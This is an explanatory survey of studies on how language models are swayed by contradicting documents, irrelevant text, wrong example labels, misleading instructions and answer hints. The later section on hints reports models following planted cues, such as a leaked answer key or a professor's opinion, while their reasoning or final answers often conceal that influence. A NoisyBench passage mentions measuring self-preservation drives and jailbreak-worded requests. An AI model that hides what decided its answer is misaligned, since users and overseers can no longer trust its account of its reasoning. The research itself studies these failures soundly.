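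Instructions worked less well in *Task Matters*. Sun and colleagues asked each model the same question in several wordings and kept only the beliefs it expressed consistently. They then built several tasks around each belief, using passages that agreed with it, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. Contradictions hardly affected how well the models copied a sentence from the passage. But when the task was to answer from the passage alone, all six models did worse if the passage contradicted their beliefs. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with ones that agreed with its beliefs.

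GPT-5.2 did even worse on the opposite task, answering from memory alone with the passage as a distraction. Its accuracy was 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an absurd one and 33.7% with a plausible one. The model relied too little on the context in the first task and too much in the second, so a method that only increases reliance on context would help with the first and hurt the second.

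GPT-5.2 did much worse than GPT-5.5 at ignoring a passage, but the two tests used very different contexts as well as different models. Jeripity Venkata used one sentence with a random name in it and warned of errors. Sun and colleagues took their plausible contradictions from datasets in which a question has two or more acceptable answers, each with a genuine supporting passage, so some of those contradictions may be true. The 33.7% therefore measures how often the model reported its earlier belief when asked to, not how often it was right.

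Repetition also affected the models. In another task, they received one passage for each of two answers and should have mentioned both. When each passage appeared once, 23.1% of the errors were responses that gave only the answer contradicting the model's belief. This share rose to 48.1% when the contradicting passage was repeated several times, although the copies contained no new evidence.

Users may also want something between the two extremes. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Adapt to Varying User Needs?*, gave models one of three instructions:

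- use only the documents, and answer "I don't know" if they don't help
- prefer the documents, and fall back on memory
- prefer memory, and use the documents when unsure

The researchers combined each instruction with documents that agreed with the model's memory, contradicted it or had nothing to do with the question. None of the four models, from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, handled all nine combinations correctly for more than half of the questions. This test is strict, since a model that was right 90% of the time in each combination, with independent errors, would get all nine right for only 39% of the questions.

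The instruction to use only the documents had opposite effects on the two model families. When the documents contradicted the models' memory, it lowered accuracy by up to 10.2 points in Llama 3.1, compared with the other two instructions, but raised it by nearly 20 in Qwen2.5. An instruction tuned on one model may therefore lower accuracy on another. Even wording that has nothing to do with sources can matter. Fouilhé and colleagues compared an ordinary question about a capital with an unfinished sentence that began "Of course, the capital of ...". In Qwen3-14B, this change shifted the share of remembered answers by 95 points. Measurements of how far a model relies on its context therefore apply only to that model with that prompt.

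Conflicts between context and knowledge can also distort the grading of such experiments, because researchers often use a language model as the judge. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, the question was whether you can treat a toothache at home. The reference answer was yes, and the passage recommended sandpaper and motor oil. A model repeated the passage's advice, as the task required, and GPT-4o marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous. On 50 answers, GPT-4o's agreement with a human grader was 0.79, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between two humans was 0.90.

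### False evidence about health

In medicine, following a false document can do harm. Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) tested six models on 49 questions about whether a treatment works, 22 of them about COVID-19, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*. Human assessors had already sorted real web documents into helpful ones, which agree with the medical consensus, and harmful ones, which contradict it. The researchers added documents fabricated to mislead and gave the models one document at a time. The table shows how often GPT-5 reached the correct conclusion when the question was neutrally worded.

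| Document supplied | General health | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 86.3% |
| Helpful | 98.7% | 94.8% |
| Harmful, from the web | 43.4% | 80.2% |
| Fabricated, most misleading kind | 2.6% | 31.1% |

On general health questions, a single harmful web page roughly halved GPT-5's accuracy, and the most misleading fabrications reduced it to almost zero. The other five models showed the same pattern. With only 27 general questions, the accuracy without a document is uncertain (the interval runs from 66.7% to 96.3%), but the drops are far too large to result from that uncertainty alone. Showing a model only one document is also a severe case, since models could remain accurate when helpful evidence accompanied the misleading document.

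Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that the models coped better with COVID-19 because developers had given that subject special attention in later training, but the experiment can't distinguish this explanation from two others. One is the popularity effect, since people have written far more about COVID-19 treatments than about using duct tape on warts, one of the general topics. The other is that the two sets of questions came with different documents, and the false ones about COVID-19 may have been less convincing.

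### Whether the model mentions the conflict

More recent models still follow false documents. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, November 2026) reports results for Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The test used 86 advanced questions in psychology, economics and health that every model had answered correctly in at least 80% of attempts. For each question, a language model wrote a document supporting a believable wrong answer. When the questions were multiple-choice, most answers followed the document. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept the correct answer more often than the other models.

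Only about a third of the answers told the user about the contradiction. Those that did were much more likely to keep the correct choice, although Gemini and Qwen sometimes pointed out the contradiction and followed the document anyway. Gemini and the two open-weight models, Qwen and DeepSeek, mentioned the contradiction more often in their reasoning, which chat programs often hide, than in their answers.

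In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues put the false documents into realistic requests, from updating personal notes to drafting an official leaflet. GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the error, while Claude Sonnet 5 more often refused. Nearly all responses mentioned the conflict when the documents were least plausible, but about 25% did when they were most plausible. The models themselves rated the documents' plausibility, and another model judged the responses.

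Some of this fall is reasonable, because a convincing document can be a good reason to change an answer. The models also sometimes reported a conflict when the document was based on the correct answer, so a warning isn't always justified. But a model can adopt a document's claim and still add a note that it would otherwise have answered differently, which gives the user a reason to check.

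## Does irrelevant context change the answers?

Irrelevant context should not affect an answer. For instance, a page about the town's football club should not change the odds of the answers 1931 and 1936.

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, tested models against this standard in school mathematics. They took 100 problems that models of the time could solve and added one irrelevant sentence to each. In one problem, the reader has to work out Jessica's age from Claire's, and the added sentence is about the age of Claire's father twenty years ago. When Codex, an early OpenAI model, wrote out its reasoning, it solved 95.0% of the original problems but 72.4% of the altered ones. Its accuracy on the altered problems was 63.1% when the added sentence was on the same topic as the problem and 80.7% when it was on a different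 topic.

Codex solved only 6% of the problems correctly regardless of which irrelevant sentence was added. This measure is strict because a single error in about 40 versions of a problem counted as a failure. Codex was still able to solve nearly all the altered problems. When it made 20 attempts at each one, at least one attempt was correct 99.7% of the time, and the most common answer was correct 88.1% of the time.

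Some newer models withstand such sentences almost completely. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, altered 100 school problems in seven ways, at up to five levels of severity, and ran the 4,473 resulting tests on four models. One kind of alteration adds irrelevant but plausible sentences, and another pads the problem with material that is on topic but unnecessary. The score for each kind gives more weight to tests in which more of the text changed:

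stability = sum of (correct × share of text changed) / sum of (share of text changed)

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Model | Accuracy on original problems | Stability, irrelevant sentences | Stability, padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

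Golsefid also reports a "collapse point", the lowest severity level at which a model's accuracy falls below 80% of its accuracy on the original problems. GPT-4o-mini reached it at level 1 for irrelevant sentences and level 3 for padding, while the other three models never reached it for either. General ability can't explain this, since Phi-4-mini was the weakest of the four on the original problems and didn't collapse. All four models collapsed when the added text contained instructions that conflicted with the task.

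School problems are a narrow test, however. These problems have been public since 2021, so the models may have seen some of them in training, and each model answered each altered version only once. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) instead generated new problems from graphs of linked quantities, which let them control exactly how much irrelevant material each problem contained. They found that the irrelevant material affected both the steps the models chose and their arithmetic.

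### Gains and losses that cancel

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, measured the gains and losses on individual questions that an average can hide. They placed 10,000 tokens of pseudo-words, which are random strings such as "grfogdm", before questions from four benchmarks:

- MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects
- GPQA-Diamond, multiple-choice questions in advanced science
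- Humanity's Last Exam, very hard questions from experts
- SimpleQA Verified, short factual questions

They used up to 500 questions from each benchmark and eight models, with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. Each model answered each question 20 times without added text and 20 times with it, twice for each of ten pseudo-word contexts. For question i, let Δ_i be the accuracy with the added text minus the accuracy without it. With N questions, the two measures are

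instability = (|Δ_1| + |Δ_2| + ... + |Δ_N|) / N

worst-tail degradation = −(average Δ_i over the 10% of questions with the lowest Δ_i)

Suppose the added text raises accuracy on one of a test's ten questions from 20% to 80%, lowers it on another from 90% to 30%, and leaves the other eight unchanged. The average change is zero, but instability is 12 points and worst-tail degradation is 60 points.

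Both measures tend to be above zero even if the added text has no effect, because 20 attempts give only a rough estimate of accuracy. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, two sets of 20 attempts will differ by about 13 points on average by chance. Zhang and colleagues therefore simulated the whole experiment using only answers given without added text, and subtracted the resulting instability and degradation from the measured values. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, this reduced instability from 4.6 to 2.4 points and worst-tail degradation from 20.6 to 10.0.

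The table shows the corrected results for six of the models on GPQA-Diamond, in percentage points except for the first column of figures.

| Model | Accuracy without added text | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63.8% | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.1% | −0.8 | 6.2 | 21.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70.0% | −0.2 | 3.0 | 7.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 50.7% | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
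| gpt-oss-120b | 63.4% | −2.1 | 1.2 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57.2% | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any of the four benchmarks, and its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by at most 12.2 points. Mistral Large 3's average fell by 3.0 points on GPQA-Diamond, but its accuracy on the worst-affected 19 questions fell by 53.2 points. Average accuracy changed more for some other models, with DeepSeek V4 Pro losing 5.9 points on SimpleQA and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gaining 8.5 on GPQA-Diamond.

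The correction for chance seems to remove too much in places. Instability is the average size of the changes, so it can't be smaller than the size of the average change, yet gpt-oss-120b has an instability of 1.2 and an average change of −2.1. In a separate check, the researchers used half of the attempts to pick out the worst-affected tenth and the other half to measure its loss. The losses were usually somewhat larger than in the table, for example 15.6 points for GPT-5.5.

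Some answers were better with the pseudo-words, and others were worse. When asked which team came second in a Champions League group, GPT-5.4 correctly answered Liverpool without the pseudo-words but wrongly answered Napoli with them. When asked which of several vowels lacks a vertical axis of symmetry, it correctly answered E with the pseudo-words, but without them it answered Z, which isn't a vowel.

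The worst-affected questions mostly differed between models. On MMLU-Pro, two models' lists of their 50 worst-affected questions shared about eight questions on average, compared with about five expected by chance. Sampling noise doesn't explain the low overlap, since each model's changes were fairly consistent between the two halves of its attempts.

For GPT-5.4, the changes were somewhat larger on questions that it already answered inconsistently without added text (a correlation of 0.21), but they were about equally likely to help or hurt. This would be expected if two candidate answers sometimes have nearly equal scores, so that a small change in the scores can reverse their order. Even a short unrelated sentence can shift the scores. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that putting "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowered the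 internal score for "Berlin" in small open models.

GPT-5.4 was also unstable when the irrelevant context was random web pages instead of gibberish, and most unstable when it was a series of unrelated questions and answers. Ten pseudo-word tokens were enough to cause some instability, though mostly on different questions from the ones that 10,000 tokens affected. Zhang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which adding a single space to the end of a prompt changed a model's answer, so part of the instability may come from making any change to the prompt.

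A more accurate model can be less stable. Google's instruction-trained version of Gemma 4 12B scored 20 points higher on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, than the version without that training. But its worst-tail degradation was also higher, at 40.7 points compared with 24.5.

### Larger losses on NoisyBench

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) found much larger drops in average scores. Its benchmark, NoisyBench, combines 11 datasets covering answering from documents, reasoning, using tools, and alignment, which here means avoiding social bias and signs of a drive for self-preservation. Seven models answered 2,766 questions, each under four conditions: nothing added, random documents, random chats between other users and a chatbot, and hard negatives. Most of the added texts were longer than 12,000 tokens.

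Hard negatives are texts that resemble the question but don't help answer it. The document datasets already included them. For the reasoning and alignment datasets, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them, with instructions to make the problem harder by echoing "typical pitfalls, or near-miss reasoning" without changing the correct answer. These texts are irrelevant in that they contain no evidence, but they are much more misleading than a random page.

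Lee and colleagues summarise the 11 scores with a harmonic mean, which is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals. Low scores strongly affect it. For scores of 90 and 10, the ordinary mean is 50 and the harmonic mean is 18. The table shows both means for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the percentage fall from the clean condition.

| Added text | Harmonic mean | Fall | Ordinary mean | Fall |
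|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | | 80.2 | |
| Random documents | 70.8 | 9.0% | 74.2 | 7.5% |
| Random chats | 62.5 | 19.6% | 67.3 | 16.1% |
| Hard negatives | 48.0 | 38.3% | 57.0 | 28.9% |

The choice of mean matters most for the study's headline figure, a drop of up to 80%. The figure comes from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model, tested with hard negatives. Its score on one dataset of retail tasks fell from 10.2 to 0.8, which sharply lowered the harmonic mean. The ordinary mean of its 11 scores fell by 45%.

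Even for Gemini 2.5 Pro, hard negatives did much more damage on some tasks than on others. Its score fell from 84.0 to 33.0 on a dataset of questions that require several documents, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition mathematics.

Lee and colleagues cite large drops on BBQ, a test of social bias, as evidence that random text alone is enough to cause misalignment, but in their table those drops occur with hard negatives. Gemini 2.5 Pro's BBQ score fell from 94.0 to 90.0 with random documents, 84.0 with random chats and 60.5 with hard negatives. DeepSeek-R1's fell from 93.0 to 87.0, 85.0 and 33.7 in the same three conditions. A test of the self-preservation drive supports the claim better, since random chats lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on it from 84.4 to 53.7. Random text could also make a model safer. With random documents added, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 49.0% of harmful requests worded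 to get past its safeguards, up from 38.1%.

The researchers also tested the models as agents that plan in several steps and can call tools such as search and a calculator. With clean input, the agents did better than the same models without tools, but they did worse when any of the three kinds of text was added. Lee and colleagues suggest that an agent influenced by a distractor carries the mistake into its later steps and may run searches based on it that bring in more irrelevant text. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately from other explanations.

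### Why the two studies look so different

Zhang and colleagues mostly tested newer models, with meaningless text and single questions. Lee and colleagues tested older models, some of them small. Their added text was often written to mislead, and some of their tasks had many steps. They also scored answers differently. For most datasets, they counted a question as solved if any of several attempts succeeded, but in the retail and airline tasks every attempt had to succeed. Requiring every attempt to succeed produces low scores, which the harmonic mean weights most heavily.

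Both studies tested gpt-oss-120b on GPQA-Diamond questions. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) did too, preceding each question with either long extracts from Shakespeare's plays or an unrelated problem that the model had just solved.

| Study | Added text | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Pseudo-words | 63.4% | 61.3% |
| Lee and colleagues | Random documents | 78.2% | 75.3% |
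| Lee and colleagues | Hard negatives | 78.2% | 73.2% |
| Lee and colleagues | Random chats | 78.2% | 65.9% |
| Rodionov and colleagues | An earlier problem | 78.3% | 72.5% |
| Rodionov and colleagues | Shakespeare | 78.3% | 57.6% |

On this benchmark, the first two studies found similar losses from text unrelated to the question: 2.1 and 2.9 points. Most of their apparent disagreement therefore comes from the other distractors, tasks and models. The loss of 20.7 points when the added text was Shakespeare is harder to explain. Lee and colleagues' more lenient scoring could hide some of the damage from random documents, but the two studies' scores without added text are almost identical, which suggests that scoring made little difference here.

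Results also depend on the rest of the prompt. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new language model, describes a 30–40% fall in factual accuracy when irrelevant documents accompany a question. But the prompt first gives four worked examples whose documents do support the answers, so it is reasonable for the model to look for the next answer in the documents too. Training on questions with irrelevant documents reduced the fall to 10%.

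### Does more reasoning help?

Many models can reason by writing out intermediate steps before answering, and some let the user choose how much effort the model puts into this. Zhang and colleagues found that reasoning reduced instability. Moving GPT-5.4 from no reasoning to low effort sharply lowered both of their measures of instability, although going from medium to high effort did not reduce worst-tail degradation further. GPT-4.1 has no such setting, but asking it to think step by step cut its worst-tail degradation on MMLU-Pro from 19.7 points to 6.4. On SimpleQA the drop was smaller, from 11.8 points to 7.6, perhaps because reasoning can't supply a fact that the model doesn't know.

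Lee and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They had models answer each question five times, sorted the answers by length and compared the accuracy of shorter and longer ones. With hard negatives, longer answers were less accurate on every benchmark in this test, while without distractors they were more accurate on some benchmarks and less accurate on others.

This comparison doesn't show that the extra length caused the errors. An answer may run long because the model has already made a mistake and is trying to correct it. Zhang and colleagues set the reasoning effort in advance, so their results are better evidence of what happens when a user asks for more reasoning. But their pseudo-words gave the models nothing to reason about, whereas models can spend extra reasoning steps on a hard negative. In another test by Lee and colleagues, models wrote more and answered less accurately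 as the added text became more similar to the question.

Unrelated text tends to shorten the reasoning instead. Rodionov and colleagues found reductions of up to 74%. On GPQA-Diamond, gpt-oss-120b fell from an average of 10,762 reasoning tokens to 3,711 when text from Shakespeare's plays came before the question. The models hardly discussed the plays, beyond noting that they were irrelevant. They mainly cut the checking of their answers. In Qwen3-32B, the reasoning before the first candidate answer became 12.4% shorter, while the reasoning after it became 36.1% shorter.

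Rodionov and colleagues then tested whether more checking would help. They took reasoning that two models had written on 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems, with Shakespeare's plays placed before each problem in the prompt, and added the sentence "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of it. They then let the models continue, with the plays either still in the prompt or removed.

| Condition | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5-27B |
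|---|---|---|
| No added text | 72.7% | 74.5% |
| Shakespeare | 67.0% | 67.8% |
| Shakespeare, then a recheck with the plays kept | 68.3% | 68.5% |
| Shakespeare, then a recheck with the plays removed | 71.8% | 69.3% |

When the models rechecked their answers with the plays still present, Gemma solved about five more problems out of 400 and Qwen about three more, but either gain could be due to chance. Removing the plays let Gemma recover most of its loss, but Qwen recovered much less. Additional reasoning therefore seems to do no harm when the added text is plainly irrelevant, though the text can make the reasoning less effective.

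None of these experiments tests the disputed case by varying the amount of reasoning while holding hard negatives fixed. A fair comparison would have the same models answer the same questions at several preset levels of effort, with no added text, with unrelated text and with hard negatives. It would need many attempts per question to detect gains and losses on individual questions that cancel out in the average. Each level of effort would need its own baseline without added text, because reasoning also improves accuracy on clean questions. At low effort, GPT-5.4's accuracy on MMLU-Pro without pseudo-words rose from 81.2% to 87.9%, which may have left fewer uncertain answers that irrelevant text could change.

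## Do wrong examples, hints and source labels mislead models?

Mislabelled examples, an instruction for a different task or a remark that a professor chose option B can all suggest an answer or a task without offering evidence, unlike false documents, which usually contain something that looks like evidence.

Worked examples are a common way to give a model a new task without changing its weights. The prompt contains a few inputs with their outputs, followed by a new input, and the model infers the task from the examples. This is called in-context learning. A prompt for sorting film reviews might contain four reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", and end with a fifth, "A wonderful film", for the model to label.

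To find out what models take from such examples, researchers change the labels.

| Review in the prompt | Correct | Random | Flipped | Meaningless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A delight from start to finish" | positive | positive | negative | foo |
| "I walked out after an hour" | negative | positive | positive | bar |
| "None of the jokes work" | negative | negative | positive | bar |
| "Superb acting" | positive | negative | negative | foo |

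The random labels follow no rule, but they still show that the inputs are film reviews and that the answer is one of two words. A model that already knows what "positive" means can therefore label the fifth review correctly. The flipped labels reverse the usual rule. A model that picks up the reversed rule will answer "negative", which counts as an error if the researchers score against the usual labels. With meaningless labels, the model can't use what the words mean and has to learn the rule from the examples.

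Low accuracy with flipped labels is a sign that a model has learned from its context. A model that judged film reviews perfectly but ignored the example labels would score 100% with random or flipped labels and 50% with meaningless ones. A model that learned only from the labels would score about 50% with random labels, 0% with flipped ones and 100% with meaningless ones.

### How much do the labels matter?

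Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, reported that replacing the correct labels on a prompt's examples with random ones did little harm. They tested six language models, including GPT-3, on up to 26 datasets, usually with 16 examples in the prompt. Random labels generally lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple-choice tasks.

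Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences lowered them by 3 to 16 points in most setups. Using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted the label directly. Min and colleagues concluded that examples mainly show a model what the inputs look like, which answers are possible and how to format them.

Yoo and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, objected that the averages hid large differences between datasets. On one hate-speech dataset, the accuracy of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, differed by as much as 80 points between all-correct and all-wrong labels. The researchers fitted a straight line to accuracy as the percentage of correct labels, s, varied:

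accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × s

The slope β₁, called the sensitivity, averaged up to 0.309 over 17 datasets, so each additional percentage point of wrong labels lowered accuracy by about 0.3 points. At that rate, random labels in a two-label task, which are right half the time, would lower accuracy by about 15 points. The slope for individual datasets ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815.

A second measure gives the share of the examples' benefit that depends on correct labels:

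effect ratio = (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with random labels) / (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy without examples)

If a model scores 50% without examples, 70% with correct labels and 65% with random ones, the ratio is 5/20, or 0.25.

Yoo and colleagues also found that sensitivity to wrong labels was low on tasks where the model barely beat random guessing. If a model can't learn a task from correct examples, wrong ones will barely lower its accuracy, so some of the apparent robustness to random labels probably came from models not using the examples at all.

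Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, tested how models of different sizes respond to flipped labels. They put 16 examples of each label in the prompt and flipped a growing share of the labels. The accuracy of small models changed little, and even the largest of the original GPT-3 models fell only to about chance. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5% when all the labels were flipped. If it had reversed every one of its original answers, it would have scored about 10%.

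Following flipped labels can be reasonable. One wrong label among 32 is probably a mistake, but 32 reversed labels are strong evidence that the user means something unusual by the words. This may also explain why the result seems to clash with Fouilhé and colleagues' finding that larger models more often stuck to a remembered fact when given a false sentence that contradicted it. A single sentence is much weaker evidence than 32 consistent examples.

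Training, as well as size, affects how models respond to wrong labels. After instruction tuning, which is further training on many tasks phrased as instructions, Google's PaLM models became better at learning meaningless labels but less likely to follow flipped ones. When all labels were flipped, the original models' accuracy fell as low as 31%, while the tuned models' accuracy did not fall clearly below chance.

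Some small models can learn flipped labels too. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that every model it tested did so on tasks that involve understanding a text, including two with only 1.2 and 1.3 billion weights. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) concludes that small models can't, partly because none of their answers matched both the true label and the flipped one. But with two labels, the true and flipped ones always differ, so no answer could match both. It is more informative that 51.6% of the answers on one set of film reviews matched the flipped labels, about what guessing would give.

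Real prompts are more likely to contain a few wrong labels than to have every label reversed. Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2025), in *Context Parametrization with Compositional Adapters*, gave Llama 3.1 8B 16 example questions from MMLU, two or four of them with wrong answers. In another test, four examples appeared twice, once with the right answer and once with a wrong one. The researchers compared ordinary prompting with their method, COMPAS, in which a generator network turns groups of examples into small sets of extra weights. The model adds these sets together and answers with only the new question in its input.

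| Examples | Accuracy, ordinary prompting | Accuracy, COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 66.5% | 72.2% |
| 2 of 16 wrong | 62.1% | 71.3% |
| 4 of 16 wrong | 58.7% | 69.4% |
| 4 with contradictory copies | 57.9% | 68.4% |

With ordinary prompting, four wrong answers lowered the score by 7.8 points, a larger drop than Min and colleagues typically found when every label was random. The drop is hard to justify, because a wrong answer to one algebra question is almost no evidence about the answer to the next.

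COMPAS lost only 2.8 points. Jukić and colleagues suggest that compressing each example reduces the influence of the bad ones. But they also trained the generator on questions from the same benchmark, so the model may have depended less on the examples. Testing it with all 16 answers wrong would help distinguish these explanations, since a model that still scored about 70% could hardly be using the answers.

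### Instructions for the wrong task

*Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (Webson and Pavlick, 2021) tested misleading and irrelevant instructions on a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. One correct instruction puts the words "Are we justified in saying that" before the second sentence. A moderately misleading instruction asks whether the second sentence paraphrases the first, and an extremely misleading one asks whether the text is sports news. Irrelevant versions replace the instruction with an unrelated sentence, such as one about boiling bonito flakes for stock.

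When the models also had labelled examples, they did as well with irrelevant sentences as with correct instructions. With 16 examples in its prompt, GPT-3 did about equally well with correct, irrelevant and misleading instructions, but much worse with no text between the input sentences.

Webson and Pavlick see this as a reason to doubt that models understand instructions as people do. But the labelled examples show the real task, so it is sensible for a model to ignore an instruction that contradicts them. Tests without examples are better evidence. A model that is asked only whether a text is sports news, but instead judges whether one sentence follows from another, is relying too little on its context.

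Without examples, only the instruction-tuned T0 models did much better than chance. The version with 3 billion weights scored about the same with correct and misleading instructions. T0++, which was trained on more datasets, did distinguish between them, but it still judged the sentences surprisingly well under misleading instructions. Newer models appear to follow instructions more closely, as in Jeripity Venkata's test of answering only from a document.

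### Hints, and whether models admit using them

A prompt can also hint at an answer without stating it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always "A". A run of As is weak evidence that the next answer is also A, since whoever wrote the questions may have put every correct answer first. The problem was that the models' written reasoning never mentioned such biases, even though they systematically influenced the models' answers, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026).

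Later studies measure the two effects separately. They give a model each question with and without a hint, then select the cases where its answer changes to the one the hint suggests. Another model judges whether the written reasoning in those cases mentions the hint's influence.

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) gives an example in which a reasoning model was asked which culture built temple mounds. It correctly answered "Mississippian" without a hint, but "Hohokam" when told that a Stanford professor had chosen it. In one response, the reasoning favoured Mississippian and then deferred to the professor. Another response stated that the Hohokam were known for their temple mounds and gave no sign that the professor's opinion had mattered.

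The hints changed about 10% to 30% of the reasoning models' answers, while 1% to 5% changed for other reasons, such as randomness in the model. When the professor's opinion changed an answer, DeepSeek-R1 described that influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a related model without reasoning training. Another hint was a black square, which marked the correct option in every example and then a possibly wrong option in the real question. The models described its influence in only 17% to 35% of cases. When a user replied "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", the models almost never mentioned the reply as their reason for changing their answer.

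Anthropic's 2025 study measured how often six kinds of hint changed models' answers and how often the models' reasoning mentioned the hint's influence. According to Young, the reasoning mentioned it in 25% of the changed answers for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA-Diamond. For each question, all the hints pointed to the same wrong option. The table covers the five hints that were added text. The share of changed answers is Young's count for each hint divided by its 5,976 runs.

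| Hint | Answers that changed to match | Of these, reasoning admitted it |
|---|---|---|
| A leaked answer key gives this option | 54% | 79.4% |
| The grading system expects this option | 47% | 77.7% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is correct | 34% | 53.9% |
| A data tag lists this option as the answer | 26% | 69.9% |
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 11% | 35.5% |

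The order of the hints by how often they changed answers makes some sense, because an answer key, even a stolen one, is better evidence of the correct option than a professor's opinion, and a model's own earlier answer adds little. Using a stolen key may still be wrong for other reasons, so it is especially important that the model's reasoning mentions it. The low admission rate for the last hint may be partly an artefact, because some of those answers probably changed by chance and not because of the hint.

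Admission rates varied from 39.7% in Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% in DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice its rate in Anthropic's study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible changes to the model and a broader definition of admission.

The measured rate can depend heavily on what counts as an admission. The rates above come from a judge that assessed whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method first searched for phrases such as "professor believes" and counted any match as an admission. For the professor hint, it gave a rate of 97.3%, compared with 53.9% from the judge. The models therefore nearly always mentioned the professor, but often without making clear that the professor's opinion had decided their answer.

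Even a clear admission in the reasoning may not reach the user. In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched for hint-related words separately in the reasoning and in the final answer. When a model followed a hint, such words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both places in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. None of GPT-OSS-120B's final answers in 819 cases contained them.

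These figures are approximate because the search words included common ones, such as "source" and "consistent", that long reasoning can easily contain by chance. The prompt asked the models only to select one option, so a short answer that omits the hint isn't necessarily an attempt to hide it. But a user who sees only that answer can't tell that a hint determined it.

### Does it matter who suggested the answer?

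Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, varied the supposed source of a wrong answer. They took 1,000 English questions from MMLU-Pro and 1,000 each in Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu from IndicMMLU-Pro, a similar benchmark for Indian languages. For each question, they picked one wrong option at random and added a sentence such as "A subject expert chose option C". Other versions attributed the same option to most people, another AI assistant or a student. Four models answered 11 versions of each question, giving 220,000 answers in total.

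One version was a neutral prompt without the added sentence, needed because a model that doesn't know the answer will sometimes pick the planted option even when no sentence names it. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly under the neutral prompt and picks the planted option on 8 of the 50 it gets wrong. With the sentence added, it picks the planted option on 22 questions: those 8, 9 others it had already got wrong and 5 it had got right. The plain adoption rate is 22%, but only 5 of the 50 correct answers, or 10%, changed to the planted one.

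The study's main measure is this second figure, a switch rate that works like the override rate in Yang and colleagues' tests of unreliable tools. It excludes replies without a valid answer. For GPT-5.4, the plain adoption rate across the four sources was 21.4% and the switch rate was 10.1%. The control removes errors the model would have made anyway and questions it couldn't answer, where deferring to an expert may be sensible. It doesn't remove lucky guesses, because each model answered the neutral prompt only once.

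The table shows the switch rate for each source.

| Model | Expert | Most people | Student | Another AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0% | 12.9% | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 66.0% | 9.1% | 14.5% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.0% | 9.1% | 7.4% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.0% | 20.4% | 34.7% | 18.1% |

Across all the models, attributing a wrong answer to an expert changed 41.1% of correct answers, and attributing it to the majority changed 12.5%. This is the fairest comparison because the English sentences say that the expert and the majority "chose" the answer, whereas the student "guessed" it. The smallest rates are uncertain because Ravikiran and Vohra tested a neutral filler sentence but did not report how often models switched to the same wrong option after reading it. Some switches attributed to the weaker sources may therefore be ordinary instability in the models' answers.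 The models also had to answer without extended reasoning, and they might have checked the claim if they had been able to use it.

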